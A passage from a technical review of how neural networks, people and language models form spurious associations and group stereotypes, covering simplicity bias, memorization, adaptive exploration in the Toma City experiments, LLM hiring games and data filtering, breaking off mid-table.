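A model can predict a label from a spurious feature instead of the core feature, which goes with the label in every setting. In a picture of a duck on a pond, the duck is the core feature and the pond is a spurious one. Networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias, and a background is often simpler than an animal.

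In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a network on Waterbirds, a collection of images in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. At intervals during training, they showed the network the birds and the backgrounds separately. Its response to the backgrounds settled much earlier than its response to the birds.

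They also derive a condition for when this happens. Let the label and the spurious feature each be +1 or −1, and let α be the share of examples in which the two agree. Before training, the network's output is zero on average, so every example pushes equally hard toward its own label. All the examples push the core feature's influence in the right direction. For the spurious feature, a share α pushes one way and a share 1 − α pushes the other way, which leaves a net push of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. Each feature's influence on the output then grows at a rate that also depends on its strength β:

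Core: β_c / 2

Spurious: β_s × (2α − 1) / 2

The spurious feature is ahead early in training if β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s is the strength of the spurious feature and β_c is the strength of the core feature. Suppose β_s is 4 and β_c is 1. The last two columns show how fast the output initially moves toward the correct label.

| α | β_s × (2α − 1) | Examples where the features agree | Examples where they disagree |
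|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.1 | −1.1 |

The switch happens at α = 0.625. Above that value, the network at first gets worse on examples where the features point to different labels, such as ducks on land. In a linear model, a feature's strength is the square of the size of its values, so a spurious feature with values twice as large as the core feature's is four times as strong.

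At α = 0.50, the feature has no pull, however strong it is. This mechanism therefore needs some imbalance, which can arise by chance. If both labels are equally common, 2α − 1 is about the same as the correlation. Among 10,000 features in 100 examples, the one most correlated with the label by chance would have a correlation of 0.43, so its pull would exceed the core feature's if it were more than 2.3 times as strong. With 10,000 examples, it would have to be 23 times as strong.

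Unequal base rates can also create the imbalance. In Hamilton and Gifford's 1976 table, group and behaviour are unrelated, but 18 statements describe good behaviour by the majority and four describe bad behaviour by the minority. If the majority and good behaviour are both coded as +1, the two variables agree in 22 of 39 statements, so α is 0.56. The early pull is then the same as in a pseudocontingency, but further training can remove it if the model has an intercept.

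Fazla and Hashemi tested the condition on a small linear model and report that the model's behaviour changed where they expected. The test is less strict than it seems, because they used each feature's size as its strength, although by their own derivation they should have used the square of the size.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that, in a two-layer network, a spurious feature's early influence grows in proportion to its imbalance between the labels. They also found that if the spurious feature varies less from example to example, relative to its size, than the core feature does, the network can come to depend on it almost entirely for the majority of examples, even when the core feature predicts the label better. In their experiment with coloured digits, the output for one class depended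 almost entirely on the colour red until the second pass through the data.

### Why a perfect core feature is not enough

If the animal in a picture always determines the label, a network could rely on the background early in training and switch to the animal later. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why networks often don't make this switch. They studied tasks in which the core feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature is only partly reliable. This ruled out the explanations that the core feature was too complex or carried too little information.

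One example is a classifier that separates cows, mostly on grass, from camels, mostly on sand. When a linear classifier can fit every training example, long training moves it toward the smallest weights that still classify each example correctly by a fixed margin. If all the animals are equally easy to recognize, the classifier with these weights does not use the background, even if 99% of the cows are on grass.

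Real pictures differ in difficulty, and a large group will usually contain harder cases than a small one. Suppose the least recognizable cow on grass scores 0.5 for looking like a cow, and the least recognizable cow on sand scores 1. Grass counts as +1 and sand as −1, and the camels are a mirror image of the cows. To reach a margin of 1 on every picture, a classifier that uses only the animal needs a weight of 2. A classifier that also uses the background can manage with 1.33 for the animal and 0.33 for the background:

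Cow on grass: 1.33 × 0.5 + 0.33 = 1

Cow on sand: 1.33 × 1 − 0.33 = 1

The squared weights add up to 4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so training settles on the second classifier, which uses the background. It makes no mistakes on the training pictures. But for a new cow that scores 0.2, its output is 0.6 on grass and −0.07 on sand, so it misclassifies the cow on sand as a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They also identify a statistical skew, which occurs even when all the animals are equally recognizable. The first step of gradient descent moves the spurious weight in proportion to 2α − 1, as in the derivation above. Later steps remove this weight very slowly, because the loss flattens as the classifier improves and the steps become tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the equations exactly for the simplest case, with two features of equal size. The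 table uses their solution to show the spurious weight as a share of the core weight.

| Training time | α = 0.50 | α = 0.60 | α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Reducing the weight on the spurious feature from 26% to 13% takes 100 times as much training. In this simple case, the classifier still labels everything correctly, and the remaining weight causes errors only if new data has a stronger spurious feature or a weaker core feature.

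One experiment tested whether the statistical skew also affects neural networks. It used two copies of a set of images, one in which an added mark agreed with the label and one in which it didn't. The first copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no harder cases, so the geometry stayed the same, yet the networks relied more on the mark.

One experiment comes close to creating an error from data with no link between colour and label. The researchers tinted 18,000 training pictures of cats and dogs at random, making only about 20 greenish and the rest bluish. When all the test pictures were greenish, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

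Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels of a picture is a copy of the picture, which turns into a negative when the tint changes. A network that uses this copy does well on bluish pictures and badly on greenish ones. The failure diminished when 10% of the training pictures were greenish. The network did badly on a rare group, even though group and label were unrelated, because it used a feature that nobody would have thought to count. This is not a stereotype, since the network had not linked green with dogs or with cats.

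### Memorizing the exceptions

A large network can also fit its training data perfectly by relying on the spurious feature and memorizing the examples where that feature misleads. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens as networks grow beyond the size needed for a perfect fit (overparameterization).

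Researchers trained networks to identify blond celebrities in photographs. Most of the blond people were women, and blond men were the rarest group. To compensate, the researchers gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test pictures in the group where it did worst. The largest networks misclassified over 60% in their worst group, although their average accuracy was better. On the Waterbirds dataset, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Without the reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

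The large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. This weakens the case for Bachoc and colleagues' advice to use larger networks to help minorities.

Sagawa and colleagues think that large models learn whichever solution leaves the fewest examples to memorize. Their simulation used 3,000 examples with a noisy core feature and a very clear spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the 300 exceptions. Given the amount of noise, the best rule based on the core feature alone would be wrong about 16% of the time, leaving about 480 examples to memorize. The large models did rely on the spurious feature, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

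If the two features agree only half the time, relying on the spurious one leaves 1,500 exceptions. In that case, large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. They also did better when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

Reweighting fails in large models because a model that already fits every example has hardly any error left to reweight. Discarding examples worked better. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, with equal numbers in each group, misclassified 15.1% of the group it did worst on. Discarding most of the majority examples removes most of the hard cases that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorize.

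The penalty on large weights also matters, but its effect depends on the setting. In Sagawa and colleagues' large models, a stronger penalty helped the worst group and reduced average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that in linear regression, a stronger penalty can instead increase reliance on the spurious feature. The penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in the range where this happens. In both cases, tuning the penalty only for average performance makes the model rely on the spurious feature more than necessary.

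You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorized examples inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was as follows:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |

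Researchers switched off up to three of a network's internal channels, choosing those to which the loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points in the two minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. The drop in the minority groups suggests that the network had memorized some of their training pictures.

Accuracy on minority test pictures stayed relatively stable, as You and colleagues report. This supports the view that the channels stored information about particular training pictures. If the simpler explanation were right, and any damage changed more answers on minority pictures because the network was less sure about them, accuracy should have changed as much on the minority test pictures as on the minority training pictures. The channels can't have stored all the exceptions, since the network still got more than half of the land birds on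 water wrong in training.

It is less clear how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious feature. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) raises the question and mentions a training set with a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. If nobody else in the set has a pink background, the color identifies him perfectly, even though one picture hardly affects any overall measure of bias. Fazla and Hashemi cite a study in which a few pictures with a simple background and a hard-to-recognize object made a model depend mainly on the background.

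### When more data helps and when it hurts

More data weakens links that arise by chance, but not those that come from how the data were collected. If photographers keep taking pictures of cows on grass, a million pictures will show the same link between cows and grass as a thousand. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how the amount of data affects which features a network uses.

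They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × average cost of corrections

The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of corrections grows with the data. A simple but inaccurate rule is therefore cheapest for a small dataset, and a complicated but accurate rule is cheapest for a large one. Suppose there are three rules:

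| Rule | Cost of the rule (bits) | Corrections per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut, such as colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Complicated shortcut | 10,000 | 0 |

The core feature's total falls below the simple shortcut's after (1,000 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,250 examples. The complicated shortcut's total falls below the core feature's after (10,000 − 1,000) / 0.1 = 90,000 examples. Between these two points, the learner relies on the core feature. Beyond 90,000 examples, more data makes it worse under new conditions, although it keeps improving on data like its training data.

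Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and the researchers added either colours that were easy to use or small watermarks that were hard to learn. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. With colour as the alternative, networks used colour when data were scarce and the shape of the digit when data were plentiful. With watermarks, networks relied on shape most at a medium amount of data, then switched to the watermarks as data increased. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable clue, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks.

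Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory within these tasks, but the predictions were partly based on the behavior of other networks, because the researchers estimated how difficult each rule was to learn from how quickly similar networks learned that feature by itself. The theory also assumes that each rule uses only one kind of feature, whereas real networks shifted gradually and used mixtures of features along the way.

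The theory implies that a larger dataset could make a subtle stand-in for a group worth learning. A combination of address, job history and wording that reveals an applicant's race might be too complex to be worth learning from a few thousand loan applications. With millions, it could improve predictions enough in total to justify that complexity, if race is related to the recorded outcomes. Nobody has tested the theory on links between groups and traits, and the watermarks are a much more artificial clue than this kind of combination.

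Pretraining could move both switching points. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of what a complicated rule requires, so it could learn to use the core feature from fewer examples. By the same reasoning, it could also learn complicated shortcuts from fewer examples. Their experiments started from random weights, so they don't show which effect would be larger in a language model.

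## Can a learner that gathers its own evidence invent group differences?

In most of the examples so far, someone else chose what the learner saw. In daily life, people have some choice about whom they hire, talk to or ask for help, and they tend to go back to those who treated them well. This is adaptive exploration, in which past rewards guide what the learner tries next and therefore what evidence it sees. Even if all groups are equally helpful, such a learner can end up with plenty of evidence about one group and hardly any about the others.

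### How the evidence becomes unequal

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, describe the situation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A newcomer faces four groups and can ask one person for help in each of 40 rounds. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the newcomer doesn't know this and wants as much help as possible.

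Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a well-known method for such problems. For each group, the learner keeps a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of helping is. The curve depends on two numbers that both start at 1, written beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each refusal adds 1 to the second. The estimated rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two, the same estimate as the Rule of Succession gives.

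In each round, the learner draws one random value from each group's curve, asks a member of the group with the highest draw, and updates that group's curve, leaving the other three unchanged. The probability of choosing a group equals the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

Suppose the first choice happens to be the red group. While the other three groups remain untried, the chances for the next round are as follows.

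| Experience with the red group | Curve | Estimate | Chance of choosing red next | Chance for each other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| One success | beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 40% | 20% |
| Two successes | beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 50% | 17% |
| Ten successes | beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 79% | 7% |
| One refusal | beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 10% | 30% |

After a single success with one group, the learner still chooses another group 60% of the time. But nine out of ten requests succeed, so a group that gets ahead early usually stays ahead. The estimates for neglected groups stay near 0.50 because the learner gathers little evidence about them.

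Nothing in the learner's results would reveal the mistake. Whomever it asks, it can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds.

Bai and colleagues simulated 50 such learners. Each learner typically concentrated on one group and gave it a higher estimate than the rest. Learners that picked groups at random met all four about equally often and estimated their rates more accurately. When the groups differed, with rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, learners using Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates well. When one group started with a beta(10, 1) prior, which gives an estimate of 0.91 before any experience, the learners settled on it faster.

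The simulated learners had no prejudice and forgot nothing, and the groups were equally large. The learners' estimates for neglected groups were low because of shrinkage, as in the earlier examples with a small minority. Here, though, a group was small in the learner's sample because the learner seldom chose it.

### Visitors to an invented city

To see whether people do the same, Bai and colleagues recruited 399 online participants for a game set in Toma City, home to four groups called the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, participants worked with one person, who might earn them a point worth one cent.

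The main comparison involved 100 of the participants, for whom all four groups succeeded 90% of the time. Fifty-five chose their own partners, and the other 45 met partners the program picked, ten from each group. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point.

| | Best group | Second | Third | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, own choice | 22 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
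| Estimate, own choice | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Estimate, random partners | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

(The average numbers of meetings add up to 44 instead of 40, perhaps because they leave out groups that a participant never met.)

Each participant's groups were ranked separately before averaging, so some spread would appear even if everyone reported their experience perfectly. With ten meetings per group and a true success rate of 90%, a participant's luckiest group would succeed 9.8 times on average and the unluckiest 8.0 times. Perfect reports would therefore show a gap of about 18 points, from 98 to 80. The 17-point gap among people with random partners is no larger than this, so it is not evidence of any error in their judgment. The 44-point gap among those who chose their partners is far larger.

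Participants who concentrated more on one group saw bigger differences between the groups, with a correlation of about 0.6. In other conditions, participants first read a flattering description of one group, for example that Rekus were generous to their neighbours. This increased the differences they saw between equally good groups.

A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested what causes the effect. In two new "yoked" conditions, each participant saw a sequence of partners that someone else had chosen. In one condition they also saw that person's results, and in the other the results were shuffled. The spread in the last column is the standard deviation of a participant's four estimates, averaged over participants.

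| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 | 12.9 |
| Someone else's partners and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 | 14.3 |
| Someone else's partners, shuffled results | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 | 12.8 |
| Random partners | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 | 8.8 |

People who only watched were slightly more biased than people who made the choices, which Bai and colleagues had not predicted. If making the choices caused the bias, the watchers should have been less biased. The lopsided sample is enough to produce the bias, whoever collected it.

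Shuffling the results breaks the connection between a disappointing partner and the decision to avoid that group, but leaves the numbers of meetings as unequal as before. Bai and colleagues emphasize that shuffling reduced the spread, but it fell only from 14.3 to 12.8, compared with 8.8 for random partners. About 70% of the excess over random partners remained, so unequal numbers of meetings seem to matter more than the order of successes and failures. Some of the remaining excess is again luck, because a success rate based on six meetings varies more than one based on ten.

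Choosing one's own partners also affected the spread less in the second experiment (d = 0.43) than in the first (d = 1.14). The second estimate is more reliable because that experiment had about ten times as many people in each condition.

### The hot-stove effect

In the first experiment, the average estimate for the worst group was 42, which is hard to explain by missing evidence alone. Someone who knows nothing about a group and follows the Rule of Succession would estimate 50, and any typical experience in Toma City should raise that estimate.

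Bad luck followed by avoidance could lower a learner's estimates. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect in 2001. People avoid whatever has hurt them, so they don't find out whether the bad experience was typical. An overly good first impression leads to more contact, which tends to correct it, whereas an overly bad one lasts because it ends the contact.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that the true rate of helping in a group is 90%, and that each newcomer asks one member for help and asks a second only if the first one helped.

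| What happens | Share of newcomers | Rate they observe |
|---|---|---|
| First person refuses | 10% | 0% |
| First helps, second refuses | 9% | 50% |
| Both help | 81% | 100% |

The newcomers observe an average success rate of 85.5%, although every request had a 90% chance of success. If the true rate were 50%, the average observed rate would be 37.5%. The newcomers could all remember their experiences perfectly and still underestimate the group on average, because of when they stopped making requests.

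The hot-stove effect requires a bad experience, while in the simulations by Bai and colleagues a group can be disadvantaged just because another one was tried first. The two effects can also combine, since a refusal lowers the learner's estimate of a group and makes further contact with it less likely.

Bai and colleagues mention two extensions of the idea. In 2010, Fetchenhauer and Dunning used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People who expect to be cheated keep away from others and never learn that they were wrong. In 2011, Le Mens and Denrell showed that even a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem can form a biased impression if it always receives information about one group but has to seek out information about the other.

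### Sorting groups into jobs

Stereotypes are often more specific than "good" or "bad". People may see one group as capable but cold and another as kind but incompetent. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske argue in a 2025 sequel, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, that adaptive exploration can also produce this pattern.

Participants recommended members of the four Toma City groups for 20 jobs. The jobs fall into four types, depending on whether people associate them with high or low status and high or low trust. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on status, childcare aides only on trust, and garbage collectors on neither. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, and participants saw results only for the candidates they recommended.

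A manager in this game can generalize from one job to similar ones. If a Reku does well as a custodian, the manager may try Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers too. If a Tufa fails as a doctor, the manager may avoid hiring one as a veterinarian. A few chance results can therefore affect a whole category of jobs.

Of the experiment's 1,310 participants, those who made their own recommendations sorted the groups into different jobs more than a mayor who hired at random did. They also reported larger differences in trustworthiness and competence between the groups than people who only watched the mayor did. One participant placed Aimas mostly in jobs like doctor, Tufas in jobs like lawyer, Wekis in childcare and Rekus in garbage collection, then rated the groups' warmth and competence to match. This was an extreme case, and Bai and colleagues report that people varied considerably.

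With another 807 participants, they tested three ways to encourage exploration:

- a bonus for diverse hiring;
- a lower success rate for everyone;
- travel restrictions that made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time.

The bonus, the travel restrictions and the lower success rate all led to more even hiring and smaller perceived differences between the groups. The bonus reduced perceived differences by 0.34, the travel restrictions by 0.29 and the lower success rate by 0.69. In the main experiment, making one's own choices had increased them by 0.34 on the same scale.

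The result for lower success rates follows from how Thompson sampling works. One refusal cuts the chance of choosing the same group again from 25% to 10%. If most attempts fail, the learner keeps moving between groups and collects similar amounts of evidence about each. The illusion therefore depends on most encounters going well.

### Language models as hiring managers

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the hiring game to language models. The prompt tells the model that it is a consultant in Toma City and lists the jobs. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees a vacancy with one applicant from each group, makes a recommendation and learns whether it earned a point. All the evidence builds up in the conversation. Tech Brew describes one case in which a model learned that its choice of doctor had failed, then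 began recommending members of that group as janitors instead of doctors.

To measure how strongly a model sorts the groups, Wu and colleagues use a stratification index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that fall into the four job types, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

The entropy of a group's hires is 2 if they are spread equally over the job types and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over all runs of the game, so it is 0 when every group is spread evenly and 2 when each group is confined to one job type.

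To make the scores more concrete, the last column below shows how concentrated the hires would be if every group had one main job type and its other hires were spread evenly over the remaining three.

| | Index | Equivalent share in main job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 90% |
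| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random hiring does not score 0, because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. The "frontier models" are the most advanced models tested from each family, the newest from 2025. All the frontier models sorted the groups more than people did.

The index measures a model's choices, not the estimates it would give if asked. As with the models that chose a teammate after reading fixed statements, a tiny preference can produce the same choice every time. Sorting also carries no penalty in this game, because every candidate is equally likely to succeed. The index covers only sorting, so a manager who gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0, because Tufas would be spread evenly over the job types.

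### Did the models bring the associations with them?

To test whether the models sorted groups by name, for example by associating "Tufa" with doctors, Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across separate runs. Their score is 0 if a group always gets the same mix of jobs and rises as the mixes differ more. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so a group that filled the doctors' jobs in one run often did other jobs in another.

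A comparison experiment used two models, with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with these groups. Sorting was again strong, with an index between 1.21 and 1.52, but the score for differences between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30. The models mostly repeated stereotypes from their training data.

Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning, one of the strongest sorters, also scored only 0.30 with the invented groups, which suggests that it started with some leanings. Wu and colleagues also had five models make isolated first recommendations, with no earlier results to learn from, and calculated the index for 400 of these at a time. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, while random hiring would score only about 0.02 with 400 recommendations. Wu and colleagues regard the scores as reassuring because they compare them with 0.25, the score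 for random hiring with 40 recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 without written reasoning and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19, so part of their sorting probably reflects existing associations with the names or the jobs.

The other cases give stronger evidence that the game created the differences. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.08 on isolated recommendations and 0.61 for differences between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.04 and 0.60, with or without written reasoning.

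### Newer models sorted more

Within each family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly. When neither model wrote out its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku must therefore have scored below 0.23, no higher than random hiring. Models that did better on BBQ, a common test for social bias in answers to single questions, tended to sort more in the hiring game.

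Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results. An older model that largely ignored the results would hire more or less at random, so it would treat the groups more equally. They also cite earlier experiments in which language models playing simpler bandit games tended to keep choosing the first option that gave a reward, even when another would have been better.

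In another test, the groups did differ. Each group had a 90% success rate in its best job type and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80. Guessing would give 25%.

This is a poor result, but the task was harder than it looks. Forty rounds allow only two or three trials for each combination of group and job type, and 80 rounds allow five. A manager who spread the hires evenly and then named the group with the best record would be right about a third of the time after 40 rounds and 39% of the time after 80. The models did worse and did not improve with the extra rounds.

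### What made the models explore

Changes to how the models generated their answers had little effect on sorting. Written reasoning usually reduced it slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, made a significant difference for only one of four models. Removing the game's points did not help either. Average scores were 1.13 when models assigned refugees to cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps.

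Lowering the success rate to 10% reduced sorting in the models, as it had in people, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-4o sorted less than random hiring would when it answered directly. But when Wu and colleagues replaced the uniform 10% with GPT-4o's own guesses at the share of people who could do each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, its score rose to 0.82.

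More information about the applicants also helped, especially if it was relevant. In the refugee setting, adding both age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The models relied less on the group when they had something else to explain a success or failure. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 after the additions.

Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, worked only some of the time. The most effective change was a diversity bonus. On top of the point for a successful hire, the model earned

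1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group for that type of job)

The first Tufa hired for a job type earns a bonus of 1, the second earns 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Suppose each job type comes up ten times. A manager who always hires the same group for a job type collects about 11.7 bonus points over the game, while one who divides the jobs as evenly as possible collects 26.7. Both can expect 36 points for successful hires. With this bonus, almost all the models hired more evenly than random hiring would, and more evenly than people with the same bonus, but Gemini remained an exception.

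The result shows that the models can follow an incentive to spread their hires, but not that they would judge the groups more accurately afterwards, because the bonus rewards hiring evenly across groups whatever a model has learned about them. When Wu and colleagues introduced real differences, making each group the right choice for one type of job, the bonus lowered the success rate. Someone who does not yet know whether the groups differ therefore cannot tell whether the bonus would do the same in their case.

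### When searching for oneself helps

Other experiments, by Bott and Thorsten Meiser in 2020, compared passive observers with people who searched for information themselves. They studied pseudocontingencies, in which people infer a link from totals alone. These inferences could lead to wrong judgments and poor choices, but Bott reports that this was much less likely when people searched actively.

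The two lines of research are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the groups really differ. Suppose someone consults group A 30 times and group B 10 times because A seemed more helpful at first. Most of the people consulted belong to A, and most of the people consulted probably helped. Anyone who associates the more common group with the more common outcome will conclude that A is more helpful.

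| | A helps | B helps | Helpful responses | Conclusion that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 90% | 50% | 32 of 40 | Correct |
| No difference | 90% | 90% | 36 of 40 | Wrong |

If people tend to return to the better option, they encounter it more often, so even a crude inference from totals usually favors it. This fits the finding that visitors to Toma City made good choices and fairly accurate estimates when the groups differed. When all the options are equally good, the same habit leads people to encounter an arbitrary one more often.

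The studies also make different comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared people's own choices with a perfectly even sample, which people are unlikely to encounter by chance. Experiments on pseudocontingencies usually give passive observers a skewed sample. Searching for oneself can be worse than seeing an even sample and still better than seeing a badly skewed one. In the experiments by Bott and Meiser, people who searched actively were misled less often, though they may still have made errors.

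### Biases that appear when models interact

In Toma City, the favoured group depended on early luck, so different people favoured different groups. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this explains an individual's stereotypes but not those a whole society shares. They suggest that shared stereotypes may form as people pass their impressions to one another.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how copies of the same language model come to agree. In their game, a program repeatedly pairs up 24 copies at random, and each member of a pair picks a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy sees a record of its own last five rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a larger population. With all four models tested, the copies settled on a single letter, usually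 within about 15 rounds.

Every letter would have worked equally well, but the populations settled on some much more often than others. The order of the list could not explain this, because it changed each time. In some cases, a model preferred certain letters from the start. But when the only choices were Q and M, none of the four models showed a significant preference before its first round, and the populations still tended to settle on one more often than the other.

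Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1. With no record of earlier rounds, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split. It chose M 48.7% of the time in the second round and 56.3% in the third. The share rose because the model reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. If a copy had picked M while its partner picked Q, then Q while its next partner picked M, it chose M 85% of the time in the following round. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

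A copy that has just matched its partner nearly always repeats the same letter. Once M is slightly more common, copies that choose it succeed more often, so its lead grows. When Ashery and colleagues started a Llama 3.1 population in full agreement on its weaker letter, the preference was strong enough that the population switched to the stronger one by itself.

They describe this as a collective bias among agents that have none individually. That is true of the first choice, but each copy of the model reacts unevenly to mirrored histories, which can be measured by showing a single copy an invented record. Asking the model only one question, without any history, would not reveal this.

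Separate populations tend to settle on the same letter because all the copies react in the same way. Early luck alone would not produce this agreement. If language models reacted just as unevenly to experiences with two groups of people, many copies could develop the same preference that none of them started with. The evidence so far is about letters of the alphabet, and Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about gender and race to future work.

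## Does filtering or balancing the data prevent biased associations?

Filtering training data, or balancing it by adding, discarding or reweighting examples, can weaken an association in the data. It is less clear whether either method also stops a model from forming associations that are not in the data, and careless filtering can create a new imbalance.

### Removing toxic sentences

The obvious way to test a filter is to train one language model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, but pretraining usually takes too much computing. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made the test practical by using small models. Their model learns to fill in missing words, as BERT does, from about 100 million words that include speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Training it takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than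 500 for BERT.

The bias score is the average of two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both present stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a text and measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one. A score of 50 indicates no overall bias toward either version.

Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. A model trained without these sentences was less biased, but also slightly worse at language. The loss of skill might have explained the lower bias, because models with weaker language skills tend to have lower bias scores (across nine small models, the correlation between skill and bias was 0.83). To test this, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model after removing the same number of non-toxic sentences. Its language skills declined as much, but its bias fell by less.

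This is good evidence that toxic text contributes to bias. How much it contributes is uncertain because the paper plots the scores without giving a number for the reduction, and it reports repeated runs only for a different experiment. The control sentences also matched the toxic ones in number but probably not in topic. If toxic sentences mention women or minorities unusually often, removing them also changes how much of the training text is about those groups. Other corpora may also have less toxic text to remove, since 3.1% of this corpus was toxic, compared with just under 1% of a reconstruction of BERT's training text.

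Having a larger model, Llama 3.3, rephrase the toxic sentences politely reduced bias only a little, and less than dropping them did. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama's own biases entered the text. Llama also had instructions to preserve the meaning, so its polite versions could have kept insulting claims about groups.

### How a filter changes the frequencies

Suppose a collection of web pages mentions group A 1,000 times and group B 100 times, and 30% of each group's mentions are negative. A filter removes every negative mention, but it also mistakenly removes 5% of A's positive mentions and 20% of B's, perhaps because words for B often appear in insults.

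| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative | B's share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
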